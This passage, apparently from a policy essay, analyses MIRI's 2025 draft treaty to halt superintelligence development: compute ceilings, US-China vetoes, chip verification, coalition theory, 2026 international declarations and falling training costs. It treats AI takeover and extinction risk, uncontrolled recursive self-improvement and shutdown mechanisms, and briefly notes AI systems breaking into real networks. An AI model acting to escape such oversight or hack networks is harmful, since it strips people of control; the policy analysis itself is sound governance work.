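The most detailed proposal for a pause also begins with the United States and China and brings in other countries later. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published in November 2025, is a treaty text with commentary by four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that regards superintelligence built with today's methods as a likely cause of human extinction. The halt would last until researchers knew how to build superintelligence safely, which might take decades. The drafters admit that the political will for it does not exist, and suggest building up to it in stages.

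### The draft's limits, tested between two blocs

The draft measures training by the number of arithmetic operations it takes (FLOP) and computing power in units of Nvidia's H100 chip.

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with up to 10²² operations | Free |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Allowed with approved methods, if American and Chinese inspectors at the site consent in writing |
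| Training with more than 10²⁴ operations | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Further training of models that predate the agreement | Banned above 10²³ operations |
| Clusters more powerful than 16 H100s | Only in declared and monitored facilities, within 120 days |

The two sets of limits fit together. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. The ceiling is low enough that DeepSeek's V3 model had already exceeded it, with about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. The drafters chose a cautious figure because nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it. People could keep using existing models.

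An Executive Council would run the agreement. At first its only members would be the United States and China, and it would decide by consensus. Either member could also veto decisions by the technical body that did the daily work.

The training ceiling is the easiest provision to apply between rivals, because both face the same limit. The drafters list the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks. China could object that the agreement preserves that lead, since each country would keep its existing models and the American ones are better.

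The middle band would cause more trouble, especially for partners. A Japanese university that wanted to train a medium-sized model would need a Chinese inspector's consent, and a Pakistani university would need an American's. Either inspector could refuse or demand changes, so the leader of one bloc could use that power to punish a member of the other over something unrelated to AI.

Washington's ties to the chip-making countries would make chip production easier to monitor. Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, the Dutch company ASML alone makes a machine needed to produce them, and two or three companies dominate the production of high-speed memory. Inspectors could monitor a supply chain with so few companies, although China is building its own.

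The same provisions would keep China behind in making AI chips. Any sale of chip-making equipment between members would need the consent of both leaders, so Washington could go on blocking Dutch machines for Chinese factories, and Beijing could block them for South Korean ones. The draft also bans research into better AI chips and better ways of making them. In return, China could buy finished AI chips more freely, because sales between members would normally go through. A government might accept that trade if it was sure the pause would last, but would rather have the factories if it expected the pause to collapse.

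Taiwan poses a separate problem because Beijing does not accept it as a state. The drafters point out that Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty but lets international inspectors into its nuclear facilities under an arrangement that includes the United States. They suggest a similar arrangement for chips. The precedent is useful, though Taiwan's chip plants matter far more to China and the United States than its reactors do.

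Verification starts with finding the chips. The drafters think intelligence agencies could easily locate data centers with 100,000 H100s and probably those with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. Inspectors would then have to check what the chips were doing, which they could do by measuring power use and network traffic, rerunning some of the declared work, or requiring cables too slow for training but fast enough for running finished models. Secure monitoring devices on the chips are probably two to five years away. Until then, inspectors would have to be on site, and owners would have to switch off any chips that inspectors could not check.

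The rules for inspecting suspicious sites would let either leader protect its own territory or a partner's. A government would have 24 hours to open a site once the Executive Council called for an inspection, but the council could do so only by consensus. Blocking an inspection would arouse suspicion, and both countries would also rely on their own spies and satellites. Still, a leader could easily block one if a partner begged it to.

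The research ban would require even more intrusive checks. American and Chinese officials would interview each other's scientists, and members would offer asylum to people who reported violations. The number of people to monitor is manageable, since the drafters count about 5,000 technical staff at the top AI companies, perhaps a few hundred of them critical to frontier work. But Beijing would have to let American officials question its best engineers while Washington offered asylum to any who informed on their government. It seems much less likely to agree to that than to a shared limit on training.

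### How a core of two would widen

In 2025 the drafters estimated that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably take a couple of years to catch up. The drafters therefore want nearly every country to join, and they expect American and Chinese influence to bring in most of them.

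Members could own and make AI chips under supervision, but would normally refuse to sell chips or chip-making equipment to non-members. If that was not enough, they could impose sanctions and eventually take what the draft calls "protective actions". The justification is that self-defense may require stopping a superintelligence project before it succeeds. The plan resembles the superpowers' joint pressure on countries seeking nuclear weapons. Access to chips is a strong incentive to join as long as so few countries can make them.

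A US ally that stayed out would be the hardest case. Members would promise to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures by other members against dangerous AI work in outside countries. If South Korea refused to join and kept training large models, the United States would have to let China pressure a country that it has promised to defend. The United States would probably first try to coerce South Korea on its own, as it did West Germany in the 1960s. If that failed, it would have to choose between the agreement and the alliance.

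The Non-Proliferation Treaty has survived even though India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. The drafters do not think their agreement could survive similar holdouts, because they consider a single superintelligence about as dangerous as a mass thermonuclear exchange. They also accept that countries with large economies or armed forces will join only if it suits their interests. They leave open who else might sit on the Executive Council. The offer of a seat might persuade India to join, for example, but it would also add another veto.

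### AI as a common enemy

MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) argues that rivals would accept such terms if they feared superintelligence more than each other. It lists coalitions between enemies, including Athens and Sparta against Persia, the Chinese Nationalists and Communists against Japan, and the United States and Iran against the Islamic State. The best-known example is the Second World War alliance with the Soviet Union. Winston Churchill had opposed communism all his life, but he backed Moscow as soon as Germany invaded.

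Every case on the list is a coalition that formed, so the list cannot show how often rivals fail to unite. Even the wartime allies at first failed to unite. Britain, France and the Soviet Union all had reason to combine against Hitler in 1939, but Stalin signed a pact with Germany and changed sides only when Germany invaded the Soviet Union two years later. The Chinese parties suspended their civil war in 1936, five years after Japan invaded Manchuria. A coalition against superintelligence would have to form earlier than these did, because MIRI expects no chance to recover from the first attack.

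MIRI concedes that AI is not an external enemy like a hostile state and that the danger is not yet clear, though it expects the danger to become clearer. It also notes that coalitions last only as long as the threat behind them. Members of a pause agreement could disagree about when the threat had ended. A government that believed its scientists had learned to control superintelligence would want to end the halt, while its rival might see that claim as an excuse to race.

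Walt's four components of threat offer a more exact test. He was writing about states, so the fit with a technology is uneven.

Of the sources of threat in alliance theory, offensive capability fits AI best. Recent AI systems have broken into real computer networks, and a more capable one could do worse. Proximity fits in an unusual way, because software can reach any connected computer and oceans offer no protection. For the same reason, distance cannot explain why one government fears AI more than another does. Aggregate power fits less well, because an AI has no territory or population and people can still switch off the machines it runs on. MIRI suggests imagining Amodei's "country of geniuses in a data center" as a hostile foreign power, but this helps only people who already expect AI to act on its own.

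Perceived intentions fit AI least well. Nasser's neighbors could judge his intentions from his speeches and from whom he threatened, but governments have to infer an AI's aims from experiments that researchers interpret differently. MIRI itself stresses that nobody can say with certainty why an AI made a particular choice.

A rival state can score high on all four components of threat. A moderately worried American leader may therefore fear Chinese AI more than AI in general, and a Chinese leader may feel the same about American AI. Balance-of-threat theory would then predict more bloc-building instead of a joint pause. AI also offers its users large profits, so governments have a reason to develop it despite the danger, much as Schweller's bandwagoning states sided with a threatening power for gain.

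The two leaders need not be equally afraid. MIRI finds it plausible that one of them will be fairly confident that superintelligence would kill everyone, while the other has serious doubts about its safety. In the earlier numerical example, each government needs to be at least two-thirds sure that the other will pause. If one becomes frightened and subtracts 2 from its payoff for every outcome in which anybody races, it needs to be only 40 percent sure. Its fear also makes its promise to pause more believable, which helps the doubtful government reach two-thirds.

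The result changes if the second government is not worried at all. If it values racing while the other pauses at least as highly as a joint pause, no promise will persuade it to pause, and the frightened government's low threshold is of little use. The unworried government could also demand concessions in return for its cooperation, such as over Taiwan.

### Routes that start elsewhere

Governments sometimes ban a weapon before anyone deploys it. The international protocol on blinding lasers, for example, prohibits the use and transfer of weapons designed to blind people permanently. An early ban on superintelligence would also be easier to verify, because inspectors would have to watch only training. Once a dangerous model exists, they also have to control everyone who can run it. But governments have the least evidence of danger at that early stage.

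Some smaller powers have proposed something in between. In September 2026, leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of Finland. They want companies to test models before deployment and to give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They also ask UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 21 countries had signed by the next day. The United States and China were not among the original signers.

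A body that could verify standards and summon governments in an emergency would be useful if governments wanted a pause, though the call does not ask for one. The signers also come from both blocs. Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates belong to Pax Silica, and Kazakhstan belongs to both coalitions. None of these countries builds frontier models, so they can't pause development themselves, but some have leverage over the countries that do. The Netherlands could in theory withhold ASML's machines until both powers agreed to inspections, though it depends on American protection and would be unlikely to try this alone.

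A different plan for middle powers would make a pause harder. The Paris Peace Forum (2025) promoted a blueprint by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and several institutes for countries to develop advanced AI together by pooling computing infrastructure, data and talent. This would give them more independence from Washington and Beijing and a stronger voice in negotiations, but it could also create a third frontier program that would have to stop under a pause.

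The Élysée published the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) on November 9. Nine governments and nine companies signed it, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Five of the governments, Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway, had also signed the September call. The other four were Britain, France, Japan and Sierra Leone. The United States and China did not sign. The companies that signed included Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not Google or the Chinese developers.

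The signers promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models, shared reports of serious incidents and protected channels for whistleblowers. The commitment most relevant to a pause is that developers will build mechanisms to shut down models under their control, even during training and internal use. A company with such a mechanism could obey an order to stop, but the declaration gives nobody the authority to issue one. Developers have to support independent evaluation only where it is "appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The declaration is a weak means of restraint, and *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA also thinks it lacks teeth.

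The United Nations, unlike Paris, can offer a forum to which both blocs already belong. On November 23 Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). He suggested starting with safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that countries should agree on common baselines for frontier systems and common ways to verify risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

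A year is very little time to negotiate a treaty. Washington and Moscow both wanted the Non-Proliferation Treaty, yet took almost three years to get from their formal drafts of 1965 to the signing in July 1968. The White House has also said its talks with Beijing must not drift toward global governance. Guterres's deadline may lead to agreed testing methods that later negotiators could use, but a binding limit on either country by late 2027 is improbable.

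Many UN members also want more computing power. Guterres made his appeal in Barbados, at a summit whose participants proposed regional pools of AI chips for poorer countries. Any useful pool would exceed MIRI's proposed limit of 16 H100s and would need inspectors. Pooling could both give these countries computing power and help enforce the limit, since a few shared facilities are easier to inspect than many scattered ones.

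AI companies have started to ask for limits as well. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all appealed for strict limits on the same day. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei proposed a speed limit in a recent essay to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. An American law of this kind would not bind Chinese companies, but it would partly meet the demand in the Chinese state broadcaster's post that the United States first show it can bind its own companies.

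### Doubts about arms control, and cheaper training

Traditional arms control worked best with objects such as battleships, which were few, slow to build and useless for anything but war. The same AI chip can be used for hospital work or for a forbidden training run, so inspectors have to find out what chips are being used for as well as count them. A government may fear that the inspectors will learn much else. Martin and Kelly (2026) are more hopeful in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, arguing that limits on developing and deploying frontier AI can take forms that independent auditors could check. A company may well accept such auditors from its own government, but much less readily from a rival one.

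MIRI shares some of the doubts about older models of arms control. It agrees with the AI policy researcher Helen Toner that keeping dangerous AI away from others is hard while the frontier keeps advancing, and concludes that those leading AI development must stop too. Requiring this answers one objection but makes the agreement much more demanding than the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The draft also relies on an August 2025 judgment that existing models did not obviously help much with building superintelligence, so people could keep using them with light supervision. That judgment is harder to defend now. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. If current models can already do much of the work of improving AI, inspectors would have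 to check how people use them as well as what they train, which the drafters warned might become impossible.

A limit on computing power also weakens as training becomes more efficient. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to Kaplan's figures in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. That is still up to 100 times MIRI's ceiling, so the draft would ban most frontier training today. But *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, called the low figure really bad news for most proposals that rely on monitoring large clusters. Another user replied that Anthropic's strongest models may have used more.

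The problem could become serious, judging by the drafters' own numbers. If 16 H100s need two years to reach 10²⁴ operations, about 3,200 could reach 10²⁶ in one year. The drafters also assume that the computing needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, the low end of the range Barnett cites. The table shows how many H100s could match a 10²⁶-operation model from 2026 with a year of training, if the computing needed falls by a factor of three or ten each year.

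| Year | Threefold yearly decline | Tenfold yearly decline |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 3,200 | 3,200 |
| 2027 | 1,070 | 320 |
| 2028 | 360 | 32 |
| 2029 | 120 | 3 |

Even the 2026 figure is below the cluster size that the drafters think intelligence agencies could probably find. At the slower rate, the cluster needed by 2028 would be less than half the size of the smallest cluster that Washington's November chip rule covers. At the faster rate, three chips would be enough by 2029, and MIRI's limit of 16 would not cover them.

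These figures probably exaggerate the danger. They cover a single successful training run that uses its chips efficiently, and leave out the experiments, data and skilled staff that a developer needs first. A small cluster would also reproduce only a model from 2026, which might no longer be dangerous by then. Efficiency might improve more slowly if governments enforced the ban on research, but that ban would have to cover every country with capable researchers, including those with few chips.

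Cheaper training would therefore increase the number of governments whose compliance matters. In the earlier example with five capable partners, a leader could be 81 percent sure that its rival and all the partners would comply. With fifteen equally reliable partners, that probability falls to just under two-thirds, and the leader would race even if its own allies did not object to a pause.

Negotiators could lower the limits each year, or they could measure something other than computing power. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. More efficient training produces a lower loss with the same computing power,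 so this measure would reflect progress that doesn't show up in a count of operations.

Kaplan welcomes the idea but sees drawbacks. Loss does not reflect the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. A developer could therefore stay within the limit and still make its models much more capable. The limit would also be hard to verify between rival blocs. Satellites and shipping records can help reveal how many chips a country has, but a foreign inspector would need access to the model itself to check its loss, and neither Washington nor Beijing has publicly offered the other such access.
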